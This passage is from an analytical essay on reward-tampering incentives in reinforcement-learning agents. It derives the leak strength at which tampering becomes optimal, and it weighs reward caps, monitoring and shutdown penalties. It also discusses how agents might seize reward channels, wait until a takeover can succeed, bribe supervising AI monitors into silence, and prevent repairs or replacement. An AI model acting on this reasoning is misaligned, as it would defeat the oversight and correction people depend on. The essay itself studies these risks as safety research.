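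Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treatment to a sick patient and H is the net harm to a healthy one. Setting B = M − h and H = c turns this into ε*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, so a doctor should give a treatment with a ratio of 9 whenever the probability of disease is above 10 percent. In the table, the ratio is 2 in the top row and almost a million in the bottom one.

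Here ε can be either the probability the agent assigns to a hidden route working or the weight w in a mixed objective. Both affect the agent's choice in the same way.

### The gain is continuous, but behavior jumps

An agent that can tamper can also decline to, so the ability is never worth less than zero. Its worth is the larger of zero and ε(M − h + c) − c. With M = 1,000, the worth is zero up to a leak strength ε of about 0.001, then rises in a straight line, reaching 0.09 at 0.0011, 0.98 at 0.002 and 8.91 at 0.01. For a fixed M, the worth is continuous in ε, and a small change in ε changes it by at most M − h + c times as much.

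The optimal policy, by contrast, changes abruptly at ε*. The agent never tampers below ε*, always tampers above it, and is indifferent exactly at it. *Rational decision making in medicine* makes the same point about treatment thresholds, where evidence comes in degrees but the doctor either acts or doesn't.

Just above the switching point, the agent gains almost nothing by switching, but the user may lose a great deal, depending on the kind of leak. Suppose M = 1,000 and ε = 0.0011. If the leak is a hidden route and the agent's estimate is accurate, only about one attempt in 900 succeeds, and the usual result is a slightly worse job on the task. If the leak is a mixed objective with a weight of 0.0011, tampering may work every time, since the weight only affects how much the seized reward adds to the agent's score and doesn't limit how often the agent seizes the channel. The second agent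 then does far more damage than the first, although their incentives are equal.

Under the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive, any leak, however small, can create an incentive. The test is whether the agent's expected reward would change if it did its task while the reward channel behaved as it would have after a tampering attempt. If the only downside of an attempt is lost time, which doesn't affect reward through the channel, the agent would get h with probability 1 − ε and a seized reward with probability ε. Its expected reward then differs from h for every ε above zero, so between zero and ε* the agent has a control incentive but never acts on it.

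As a task changes gradually, the optimal policy typically stays the same for long stretches and then changes abruptly. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple case in which reward equals the agent's position multiplied by a coefficient. The agent goes right for every positive coefficient and left for every negative one, so a small change in the coefficient affects its behavior only near zero. Likewise, speeding up a treadmill slightly doesn't change the best plan for an agent that runs much faster than the treadmill, but it can for one that is barely faster.

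This makes the safety margin hard to judge from the agent's behavior. With M = 1,000, an optimal agent behaves identically at leak strengths of 0.0001 and 0.001, but tampers at 0.0011. An engineer could make the leak ten times stronger, see no change, and still be very close to the switching point.

The jump does depend on the choice being all or nothing. Suppose instead that the agent can put any share x of its effort into tampering, that the attempt then succeeds with probability εx, and that the effort costs kx² whatever happens. Writing G for the extra return M − h, the net gain is εGx − kx², which is highest at

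x = εG / (2k),

or at x = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Now a smaller leak does lead to less tampering. But the first bit of effort is almost free, so the agent tampers a little at every leak strength above zero. The response can also be steep. With G = 990 and k = 1, a leak of 0.001 is enough for the agent to put about half its effort into tampering. If the cost is kx instead of kx², the best choice is again either no tampering or full effort.

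### Berge's maximum theorem

A theorem Claude Berge proved in 1959 covers both the continuous gain and the jump in behavior. It applies to choosing the highest-scoring option when the scores depend on an outside quantity, called a parameter. Here the parameter is ε, the options are the agent's plans, and the scores are their expected returns.

The theorem requires the score to be continuous in the parameter and the option together. The set of available options must vary continuously with the parameter and always be compact. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints, and any finite list of options is compact. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) states these conditions for maximization. When they hold, the best achievable score is a continuous function of the parameter, and the set of best options is compact, never empty, and upper semicontinuous.

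*Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld, 2013) defines upper semicontinuity. Let F(x) be the set of best options when the parameter is x. F is upper semicontinuous at x if, for any open set that contains all of F(x), the best options stay inside that set for all parameters close enough to x. So a small change in the parameter can remove options from the set of best ones, but it can't bring in an option that was clearly worse before.

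At the switching point ε*, the task and tampering are both best options. Just below ε* only the task is best, and just above it only tampering is. The set of best options on each side is therefore contained in the set at ε*, as upper semicontinuity requires. Full continuity would also require every option that is best at ε* to be close to a best option on both sides. This condition fails because the task and tampering are not close to each other, so an agent's behavior can jump at ε* while its expected return stays continuous.

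Upper semicontinuity can still guarantee a designer some safety margin. Suppose the agent has finitely many plans and, with an exact cut, doing the task is strictly better than all the others. Then doing the task remains the only best plan as long as the leak strength ε is below some positive threshold. The theorem doesn't give the size of that threshold, which depends on quantities such as c and M.

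The compactness requirement can easily fail if the agent can always think of a more ambitious plan. Suppose that for every positive whole number n there is a tampering plan that succeeds with probability ε/n and gives a reward of n² if it does. Success then contributes (ε/n) × n² = εn to the plan's expected return. For any fixed n, this contribution shrinks to zero as ε does. At ε = 0, every tampering plan is useless, and the agent does its task for a return of h. But for any ε above zero, the expected return grows without limit as n increases, so even the best achievable return jumps at ε = 0.

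Feinberg and colleagues prove versions of the theorem that don't need a compact set of options. For maximization, they require, roughly, that over any compact range of parameters, the options scoring above any given level form a compact set. The endless menu of plans also fails this test, because infinitely many of them score above h. It would pass if more ambitious plans carried penalties that grew quickly enough, for instance if choosing plan n reduced the reward by n² whether or not the plan succeeded.

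### No leak is small enough for every payoff

For any given M, a designer can make tampering unprofitable by reducing the leak below ε*. It doesn't follow that some leak strength is safe for every M. Solving the switching condition for M instead of ε shows that tampering has the higher expected return whenever

M > h − c + c/ε.

With h = 10, c = 1 and a leak of one in a billion, the agent does better by tampering once M exceeds 1,000,000,009. If the designer can prove an upper limit on M, putting that limit into the formula for ε* gives a leak strength that is safe for every possible payoff. If M has no limit, every leak above zero is too strong for some payoff. The gain from tampering is continuous in ε for each fixed M, but no positive ε keeps it small for every M.

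The same problem arises in a milder form if M grows while engineers are reducing the leak. Making the leak ten times weaker adds hardly any safety if the next version of the agent could collect ten times more from a seized channel. M might grow, for example, because the agent plans further ahead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can change what their users reward. In one example, a system loses 100 when it first exposes a user named Bob to conspiracy theories, and gains 100 each time it shows him more once he believes them. Influencing Bob yields a net gain only if the system plans at least three steps ahead.

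Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for worlds without chance, in which a single irreversible action changes the user's reward function. If the change raises the long-run average reward per step, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the system loses reward once but gains at every later step. In the basic model, a gain of 1 per step over H steps and a loss of 1 for the attempt give ε* = 1/(H + 1). A system that plans 1,000 steps ahead would then try to tamper with its reward even if the leak were only about one in a thousand.

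Some researchers expect the gap between M and h to be enormous for very capable systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI could get so much reward by tampering once it had taken control that, until then, it might pursue ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion. The basic model takes M as given and does not specify what limits it in practice.

### Ties and safety margins

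If an agent loses nothing when an attempt to tamper fails, the switching point is zero. With an exact cut, the agent is then indifferent between tampering and leaving the channel alone. This can easily happen on the board with rocks and diamonds. Suppose the agent scores its plans with a frozen reward function, and two equally short routes lead to a diamond, one of them across a parameter tile. Both routes get the same score. The proofs about such designs show that the agent has no incentive to cross the tile, but they don't show that it has an incentive to go around.

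If a plan that tampers and a plan that doesn't are otherwise equally good for the agent, any leak that favors tampering will lead it to tamper, even a leak of one in a trillion. The medical version of the formula excludes this case by requiring the harm of treatment to be greater than zero. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* justifies this by noting that every treatment does some harm, but nothing guarantees that every tampering attempt has some downside for the agent.

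Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that ties have this effect in Markov decision processes generally. Suppose two actions in some state have the same optimal value, meaning the return the agent expects if it takes the action and behaves optimally from then on. Xu raises one action's value by a small amount δ. Xu then uses the Bellman equation, which relates an action's value to its immediate reward and the values of later actions, to find a reward function that produces exactly these new values. Its rewards differ from the original ones by at most (1 + γ)δ. However small δ is, the favored action is now the only best one, so an agent that had been taking the other action must switch.

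Even if an agent chooses evenly at random among m tied actions, a share (m − 1)/m of its probability moves onto the favored one as soon as the tie breaks. With four tied routes, that share is 75 percent. Xu expects ties and near-ties to be common in language models, since a reasoning problem often has several equally valid solutions. A designer can also use ties by adding a small penalty or bonus that breaks them in favor of the wanted behavior.

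A penalty of this kind on tampering would raise c. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) computes how large the penalty has to be in a small gridworld where the agent can press a button to tamper with its reward. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the optimal agent still presses once at the start of an episode. The penalty has to exceed 0.0114 before the optimal agent stops pressing, although trained agents don't always learn the optimal behavior.

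A penalty can only do so much if rewards can't go below zero. In that case, a failed attempt can cost the agent at most its whole honest return. Putting c = h into the formula gives

ε* = h/M,

which is the largest safety margin available. With h = 10 and M = 1,000, even an agent that loses everything when it fails will tamper if the leak is stronger than 1 percent. To get a larger margin, the designer would have to make failure bring a negative return.

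Another way to deal with ties is to pay the agent for acting unpredictably. Xu proves that this method, called entropy regularization, makes the policy a continuous function of the reward, at the price of more random behavior. In the basic model, an agent that maximizes its expected return plus τ times the entropy of its choice tampers with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ)),

where g is the net gain from an attempt. Take c = 1 and τ = 0.1. With no leak, g is −1 and the agent tampers about 5 times in 100,000. At twice the switching point, g is 1 and it almost always tampers. If M is a million, this entire change happens between leak strengths of zero and two in a million. The policy no longer jumps, but a tiny leak can still decide what the agent does. And at an exact tie, the agent tampers half the time without having any incentive to.

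### How a spare move removes the margin

The attempt cost can disappear for reasons that have little to do with the leak. This is easy to calculate in a toy problem from Farquhar and colleagues, where an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A person blocks the short way, but the agent can push them into a river, which gives a reward of 0. With the person in the river, the short way gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Otherwise, trying it achieves nothing. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way, for a return of 10. A path-specific agent plans as if the person still blocked the short way, so it takes the long way and gets 1.

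This constructed variant, which Farquhar and colleagues did not test, has a leak. When the agent chooses the first of its two moves, it gives probability ε to the short way counting as open after a push, and it expects to find out only by trying. The plan to push and then try the short way is worth 10ε, and the long way is worth 1, so pushing is the better plan only if ε is above 0.1. The basic model gives the same threshold with h = 1, M = 10 and c = 1, because a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing.

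Now give the agent a third move. If the short way turns out to be closed, it can still go the long way and collect 1. The plan is then worth

10ε + (1 − ε) × 1 = 1 + 9ε,

which is more than 1 for any ε above zero. The leak and the payoffs are the same as before, but c has fallen from 1 to 0. The agent wouldn't even need the third move if it could check whether the push had counted before choosing its second.

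Discounting brings back a small margin, because a failed attempt delays the reward. With a discount factor of γ per move, the three-move plan is worth 10γε + γ²(1 − ε), so it beats the long way only if

ε > (1 − γ²) / (10γ − γ²).

For γ = 0.99, the switching point is about 0.002. That is some 45 times lower than in the version with two moves.

The agent uses the probability ε only to score a push in advance. If it does push, the person ends up in the river. The original path-specific agent takes the person's actual position as given whenever it chooses a move, so it will use the short way if the person is already in the water. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by making the agent act at random 10 percent of the time. It sometimes pushed the person by accident, then took the short way, and its average return rose to 1.43. So an agent of this type with a leak needs the leak only for its first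 move.

Farquhar and colleagues also calculate a return that subtracts 11 for a push, to represent what a designer would want. That return drops from 1 to −1 as soon as the leak passes the switching point, although the score the agent used to choose its first move has barely changed.

### A leak that reopens at every step

An agent that works for a long time may get a new chance to exploit a leak at every step. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63 percent. In the basic model, ε is the probability that the whole attempt succeeds, so it may be much larger than the probability for a single try if the agent can keep trying.

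A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much such repeated chances can matter. It compares the return of one policy in two models of the world. For a leaky design, one model could have an exact cut and the other a leak. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and R, and that at every step the two models' probabilities for the next state differ by at most ε in total variation. This means that no set of next states is more than ε likelier in one model than in the other. The two returns then differ by at most

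γεR / (1 − γ)².

The formula comes from adding up the possible errors. At each step, the models assign at most a share ε of the probability to different next states. Reaching a different state can change the later return by at most R/(1 − γ), the largest return possible, and this is multiplied by γ because the change starts one step later. The models can disagree again at every step, so taking the discounted sum over all steps multiplies the total by another 1/(1 − γ).

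For a fixed R and γ, the bound shrinks to zero with ε, so the value of a policy is continuous in the strength of the leak. But the bound is very weak for agents that plan far ahead. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, it allows a difference of 99 when γ = 0.99 and 9,990 when γ = 0.999, although the highest possible returns are only 100 and 1,000.

Part of the weakness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument adds new errors at every step even after the errors amount to more than 100 percent of the probability. They instead track the probability on which the two models still agree, which shrinks by a factor of at worst 1 − ε per step. When the models have the same reward function, this gives a limit of

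R / (1 − γ) − R / (1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 49.7 instead of 99. Lobel and Parr show that no general bound can be tighter by constructing two models whose values differ by exactly this amount. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a chance ε at each step of slipping into a state that gives no reward. Tampering is the reverse case, where an agent that gets no reward has a 1 percent chance at each step of seizing its reward channel, which then gives it 1 per step forever. The leak adds 49.7 to the agent's expected return, about half the maximum.

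Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that plans with the wrong model falls short of the best policy for the true model by at most twice the bound. In this example, twice the bound is 99.5 out of a possible 100, so almost any level of performance would satisfy the guarantee.

A leak that affects only the rewards is less serious. The version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) has a separate term for differences in reward, which grows with 1/(1 − γ) instead of its square. Xu derives the same factor for the effect of a change in reward on optimal values. Giving the ordinary reward a weight of 1 percent in a mixed objective can therefore change a plan's score by at most 1 out of 100, whereas giving the agent a 1 percent chance of seizing the channel at every step can change it by 49.7.

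The safety margin also differs between a single attempt and a leak that reopens at every step. Take γ = 0.99, R = 1, an honest return of 10 and an attempt cost of 1, and let a seized channel yield the maximum return of 100. If the agent can make only one attempt, the switching point is 1/91, or about 0.011. Now suppose the leak reopens at every step and affects only plans that involve tampering. Suppose also that, with an exact cut, all of these plans score at least 1 less than the task. The simulation lemma's guarantee that the agent prefers the task then holds only if 9,900ε is below 1, so the leak must be weaker than about 0.0001 per step. This limit is roughly a hundred times stricter than the one for a single attempt, because at this discount factor the agent in effect plans about 100 steps ahead and the leak might succeed at any of them.

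## How much is a seized reward channel worth, and does bounding the reward help?

The switching point ε* = c / (M − h + c) depends heavily on the seized return M, which the examples so far have set to convenient values. Without a limit on reward, M could be enormous. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent able to write its own updates could install a reward function that always gives the maximum. The largest standard 64-bit floating-point number is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. With an attempt cost of 1, a return that large puts the switching point below one in 10³⁰⁸, and no engineer can reduce a leak to that level.

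A cap on reward rules out payoffs like this. The size of the leak the designer can then tolerate depends on how much reward the agent gets from honest work, how far ahead it plans, and what happens to it if an attempt to tamper fails.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study an idealized agent whose reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, first passes through a device they call a delusion box, which the agent can program. The box initially passes everything on unchanged, but a reward-maximizing agent programs it to report a reward of 1 at every step. The agent can still see the world and reason about it, but its reward no longer depends on what happens in it.

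Ring and Orseau argue that agents with some other aims would use the box too. An agent that has to predict its own observations would make the box produce predictable ones. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, because made-up observations teach it nothing about the outside world.

Their argument doesn't show that a tiny leak is enough. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Ring and Orseau make the assumptions least favorable to tampering. If there is no box, an attempt to use one may earn nothing, while honest work may earn the full 1 per step. Tampering is then worth at least P per step, and honest work at most P r̄ + (1 − P). Tampering is certain to be the better choice once

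P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

This threshold is always at least 50 percent, and it is about 91 percent when r̄ = 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as the argument requires.

An agent may use the box at a much lower P if it loses less from a failed attempt. Ring and Orseau say that these agents are immortal and have nothing to lose by using it. In the basic model, the attempt cost is then zero, so the switching point is also zero.

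They then let the environment rewrite an agent's program. In the simple case they analyze, the only possible replacement always takes the same action and gets no reward. A reward-maximizing agent then has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact, because the box supplies the maximum reward for as long as the original program runs.

One reply to the delusion box, from Hibbard, is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair. The argument is fair for badly wrong models, but a residual leak can come from a model that is wrong in only a few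 rare situations.

### Would an agent discover that tampering pays?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in how its reward is provided. Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. From everything the agent has seen so far, its reward could be either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. In the first case the agent should improve the world, but in the second it could just as well hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

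One of the argument's six assumptions is that an advanced agent can form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people can. Critics reply that training only selects policies that happened to earn reward. Similarly, a breeder can pick the most obedient dog from each litter without any dog learning what the breeder was looking for. Cohen accepts that an agent trained for a narrow task may not think about reward at all. But an agent moved from one unfamiliar video game to the next has to find out what counts as success in each game. It must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to tamper with that observation.

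The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognizing when information is worth the effort of getting it. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce such agents, but he doesn't think it must, because he has designed an agent that violates this assumption.

A further assumption is that the agent doesn't initially consider the camera explanation far less plausible than the other. This fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer on it and a simulated game. The assumption is more likely to hold for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers.

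The fourth assumption is that testing takes the agent little effort. The agent can briefly hold a card with a different number in front of the camera and see which number its reward matches. The reward will match the card, which refutes the hypothesis the designer wanted the agent to believe.

The last two assumptions are that some course of action would let the agent secure the channel permanently, and that an advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible. Cohen thinks the agent would have to take over the world to secure the channel, because people would try to stop it.

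Cheap tests matter a great deal for small leaks. Suppose that for a price k the agent can find out whether tampering would work before it commits itself. It then tampers only if the answer is yes, for an expected gain of ε(M − h) − k, and the plan pays whenever

ε > k / (M − h).

If the agent can test first, the leak needed to make tampering worthwhile depends on the reward lost to the test instead of the reward lost to a failed attempt. With M = 100, h = 10 and c = 10, an untested attempt is worthwhile only if the leak is stronger than 10 percent. With a test that reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, a leak of about 0.11 percent is enough.

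However, the agent learns less than this from the card test, which shows what the reward depends on but not whether the agent could stop people from taking the card away. Suppose the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of 1 percent and thinks that, if the explanation is right, it has a 30 percent chance of keeping control of the camera. Before the test, ε is 0.003, far too low to justify an attempt. If the test comes out positive, ε rises to 0.3 and an attempt is worth 20 more than honest work. That result has a 1 percent chance, so the test is worth 0.2, twice what the agent gives up to run it.

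Tests can strengthen a leak only if the leak consists of the agent's uncertainty about the world, as it does with a hidden route. If the designer gives the ordinary reward a weight of 1 percent in a mixed objective, no experiment will change that weight. Cohen adds that the assumption that the agent gives up little by testing fails for very short-sighted agents, because even a brief test takes up much of the time they care about.

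### Maximum reward at every step

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* builds on this argument and concludes that tampering, if feasible, is the optimal policy for an agent that maximizes long-term reward. It compares the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear has grown up and knows its own strength, it can take the fish. An agent that understands its own computer may notice that each of its past successes ended with a high number in a particular memory location, and that it could write the number there itself. An agent that controls this location gets the maximum reward at every step, forever, whether or not anyone has asked it for anything, while an honest agent gets reward only when it satisfies a request.

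This is a good reason to expect M to exceed h, but the size of the gap depends on three quantities. The first is the agent's discount factor. If γ = 0.99, receiving a reward at every step forever is worth only about 100 times that reward. The second is the gain per step, which is the difference between the maximum reward and what honest work already earns, and this can be small. The third is how long the agent keeps control of the channel, since people may notice and repair it.

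The argument also assumes an agent that maximizes the reward it receives. A path-specific objective replaces that goal with another, so the argument helps us judge what a leak in such a design could be worth to the agent, but not how strong the leak is. Training also may not find the optimal policy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that an agent closely watched during training would have to work out later, by reasoning, that an untested action would bring more reward, which takes a good understanding of computers and machine learning.

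### What a failed attempt can cost

People will probably shut down an agent they catch tampering, so Cohen thinks tampering is a poor choice for an agent that isn't strong enough to win, and doubts that the argument applies to moderately advanced agents. In the basic model, the attempt cost is h for an agent that loses all its later reward when it fails. In that case, the attempt cost is often larger when the seized return is larger.

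With a capped reward, the two can cancel exactly. Suppose honest work earns an average of r per step, a seized channel earns the maximum of 1 per step, and both would go on forever. Then h = r/(1 − γ) and M = 1/(1 − γ), so

ε* = h/M = r.

The discount factor doesn't affect this result, because an agent that plans further ahead has more to gain from the channel but also proportionally more honest reward to lose. If honest work yields a reward of 0.9 per step, an attempt needs a better than 90 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, compared with just over 10 percent if honest work yields 0.1.

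This is a much larger safety margin than any in the earlier examples, but it exists only if the agent loses everything when it fails. For that to happen, people have to notice the attempt and be able to respond. Cohen warns against relying on other AI systems to do this. If the supervising systems also maximize reward, a more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them forever if they raise no alarm.

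The agent can also wait until it has a workable plan to take control, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts. A patient agent loses little by waiting, because it continues to collect honest reward in the meantime. The threat of shutdown may then only delay the attempt until the agent's chance of success has risen above r.

With a mixed objective, tampering may work every time. The agent then loses only what it gives up on the rest of its objective, which may be very little if it keeps doing its task after seizing the channel.

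### Capping the reward of each step

Now suppose that failure costs less than everything. If no step can bring more than 1 and honest work brings r on average, a seized channel adds at most 1 − r per step. With discounting, the most the agent can gain from permanent control is

(1 − r)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 − r) / (1 − γ).

The table compares three agents.

| Honest reward per step, r | Discount factor, γ | Largest gain from seizure | ε* if failure costs 1 | ε* if failure costs everything |
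|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 10 | 1/11, about 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 90 | 1/91, about 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 1,000 | 1/1,001, about 0.001 | 0.9 |

The cap has a large effect in every row compared with a payoff of 10³⁰⁸. But the agent in the bottom row already earns a high reward from honest work and plans about 10,000 steps ahead. For that agent, a leak of 0.1 percent is still enough to make tampering worthwhile if a failed attempt loses little reward. Each step of control adds only 0.1, but these gains accumulate over the long horizon. If the agent doesn't discount at all and its work has no fixed end, the total is unbounded even with a cap on the reward at each step.

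These figures assume that the agent never loses control of the channel. Suppose instead that at every step people have a probability ℓ of repairing it, after which the agent goes back to earning r. The largest gain is then

(1 − r) / (1 − γ(1 − ℓ)).

With a 1 percent chance of repair per step, the gain in the bottom row falls from 1,000 to about 9.9, and the switching point rises back to about 0.09. For the designer, repairs at this rate are therefore about as good as making the agent a hundred times less patient. But an agent that has seized the channel could now gain about 990 by preventing the repairs, so the designer has to ensure that it can't.

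An agent that takes over the reward program can also delete the cap, if the cap is a line in that program. The cap is safer in the agent's own planning, where the agent treats any reading above 1 as a 1 and judges its plans by the cap it has now. The agent then gains nothing by deleting the cap, just as an agent that judges the future by its current reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function.

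### A thousand small chances

A cap on reward doesn't limit how often the agent can try to tamper. An agent that makes 100 independent tries at 1 percent each, or 1,000 at 0.1 percent each, has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Whether this makes tampering worthwhile depends on how the agent's losses grow with the number of tries. If it loses c with every failure, each try has the same expected value, so if one try isn't worthwhile, a thousand aren't either. More tries raise the chance of at least one success, but they also raise the expected total loss, and the switching point for each try stays the same.

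It is different if one payment covers many tries. Suppose the agent gives up a reward of 1 to write a small program, which then makes one try at every step until it succeeds. Success comes later for some tries than for others, so the agent has to discount it. The expected gain, before subtracting the cost of the program, is

ε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) × (1 − r) / (1 − γ).

For ε = 0.001, r = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the expected gain is about 0.91, so the program isn't worth writing. Most of the successes would come too late to matter to this agent. With γ = 0.9999 instead, the expected gain is about 909. This second agent would barely break even on a single try that gave up 1 unit of reward.

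The tries also have to be independent. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.001 to a hidden route existing, and the route always works if it exists, a thousand tries are no more likely to succeed than one.

Detection can end the series early. Suppose each failed try has a 1 percent chance of getting the agent shut down. The agent's chance of succeeding before shutdown is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9 percent. An extremely patient agent that loses everything on shutdown should compare this with r, as it would for a single attempt. A 9 percent chance is high enough to justify tampering if honest work earns 0.05 per step, but far too low if it earns 0.9. Monitoring that catches only 1 percent of failed tries can therefore deter an agent that earns a high reward from honest work, even if it could try many times.

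### Capping the total

A designer can also cap the total reward over the agent's whole life. If the cap is 100 and the agent expects 90 from honest work, seizing the channel can add at most 10, however far ahead the agent plans. If an attempt loses the agent 1 unit of reward, the switching point is a 1/11 chance of success.

However, an agent that has collected its 100 has no reason to continue working. All its options are then tied, so any other small influence on its objective can decide what it does. The designer could grant a new allowance every month to keep it working, but the cap would then be monthly, and the possible gain would again grow with the number of months.

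A smoother version lets the value of additional reward taper off. Suppose the agent values a total reward of x at

u(x) = x / (x + 10),

which rises toward 1 without ever reaching it. Let honest work bring a total of 90, a failed attempt 89, and a seized channel a million. An agent that simply adds up reward would tamper at a leak of about one in a million. For the agent with tapering value, success is worth about 0.1 more than honest work, and failure costs about 0.001, so the switching point is about 1 percent. That is 10,000 times better, but still well below the 1/11 from the hard cap. The taper reduces the value of the seized million, but it also makes the agent care less about losing one unit out of 90. If failure cost the agent all 90, the switching point would be about 90 percent.

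These results apply to the best policy. Trained agents may do worse for other reasons, as they do in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, where the bounded reward depends on keeping an internal quantity near a target.

### Paying well for honest work

The gain from seizure is (1 − r)/(1 − γ), so it shrinks to zero as the honest reward r approaches the cap of 1. The gain is below 1 only if r exceeds γ, which for a patient agent might be 0.99 or 0.9999. Few tasks allow such consistent success. An agent earns much less while it is still learning or when its task is impossible, so its incentive to tamper is strongest then.

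The designer can't solve this by changing the scale. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the designer compresses the scale to run from 0.9 to 1, so the agent now earns 0.91. Seizing the channel gains the agent only a tenth as much reward as before, but each hour of poor work also loses it only a tenth as much, so the ratio that determines the switching point doesn't change.

The new scale does help if failure leads to shutdown and shutdown brings a reward of 0, which is now far below the bottom of the scale. The switching point then rises from 0.1 to 0.91, because the agent gets a high reward just for running and would lose it if the attempt failed. But it would lose just as much if it were shut down for ordinary reasons, such as maintenance or the arrival of a better model, so the new scale also strengthens the motive for survival that Ring and Orseau found in their agents.

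In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make attempts to tamper look very risky to the agent. The true rewards in their design lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could receive a large negative reward, −L. After a long period of high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might plausibly lead to that loss. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls below a fixed threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average performance eventually at least matches that of its best mentor.

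The basic model shows how this could affect tampering. If a failed attempt ends in a total loss of L, the attempt cost is h + L and the switching point is

ε* = (h + L) / (M + L).

With M = 100 and L = 900, tampering has a higher expected return than honest work only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 when the honest return is 90, or 0.91 when the honest return is 10. These figures assume the agent is certain that failure brings the loss. If it thinks the loss is only possible, the required chance of success is lower.

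### Why a capped agent may still want more certainty

A cap limits the amount of reward, but an agent that maximizes expected reward also cares about the probability of getting it. Cohen gives the example of an agent whose chance of maximal reward for the next million years is already 1 − 10⁻⁶. The agent will take an action that raises this chance to 1 − 10⁻⁷. It might, for instance, build a defense against comets because one could destroy its computer. With γ = 0.99, the improvement is worth less than 0.0001 in total reward, but the agent still pursues it because its objective sets no threshold at which the probability is high enough.

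An equally small risk can outweigh such a small gain. Cohen expects an agent that is nearly sure of maximal reward to protect its situation in ways it considers safe and to avoid anything untried, such as taking its own computer apart, because something might go wrong. How this affects people depends on whether they could interrupt the reward.

The gain from certainty can also be large. Suppose a robot earns the full reward of 1 at every step, but at each step there is a 0.1 percent chance that its owner replaces it, after which it earns nothing. With γ = 0.9999, its expected return is about 909, compared with 10,000 if the reward were never interrupted. It could gain up to about 9,091 by seizing the channel and preventing its replacement. In the formula for the gain from seizure, r has to be the average over the agent's whole future, including the time after a shutdown, so here r is about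 0.09. A designer who measured only what the robot earns while it is working would find r = 1 and wrongly conclude that it had nothing to gain.

A shorter horizon reduces both kinds of gain, and Cohen suggests agents that care only about reward in the next hour or so. The clock that ends the hour must also be secure. If the agent can stop the clock, Cohen says, the designer should ask how long that would take, rather than how long it would take to gain control of the world.

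### Reckless and timid agents

Capping the reward also has a drawback, which a puzzle in decision theory illustrates. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by 10 while lowering the probability by 0.1 percent each time. Each exchange looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ more years, and dies that night.

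Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three awkward properties: it is reckless, timid or non-transitive. In a reckless ranking, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, some finite payoff at that probability is better than the sure one. In a timid ranking, there are cases where no increase in a payoff makes up for a slight drop in its probability. In a non-transitive ranking, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. If a ranking is not timid, a large enough payoff can make up for each slight drop in probability, so a chain of such steps leads from certainty down to any probability above zero. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, which makes the ranking reckless.

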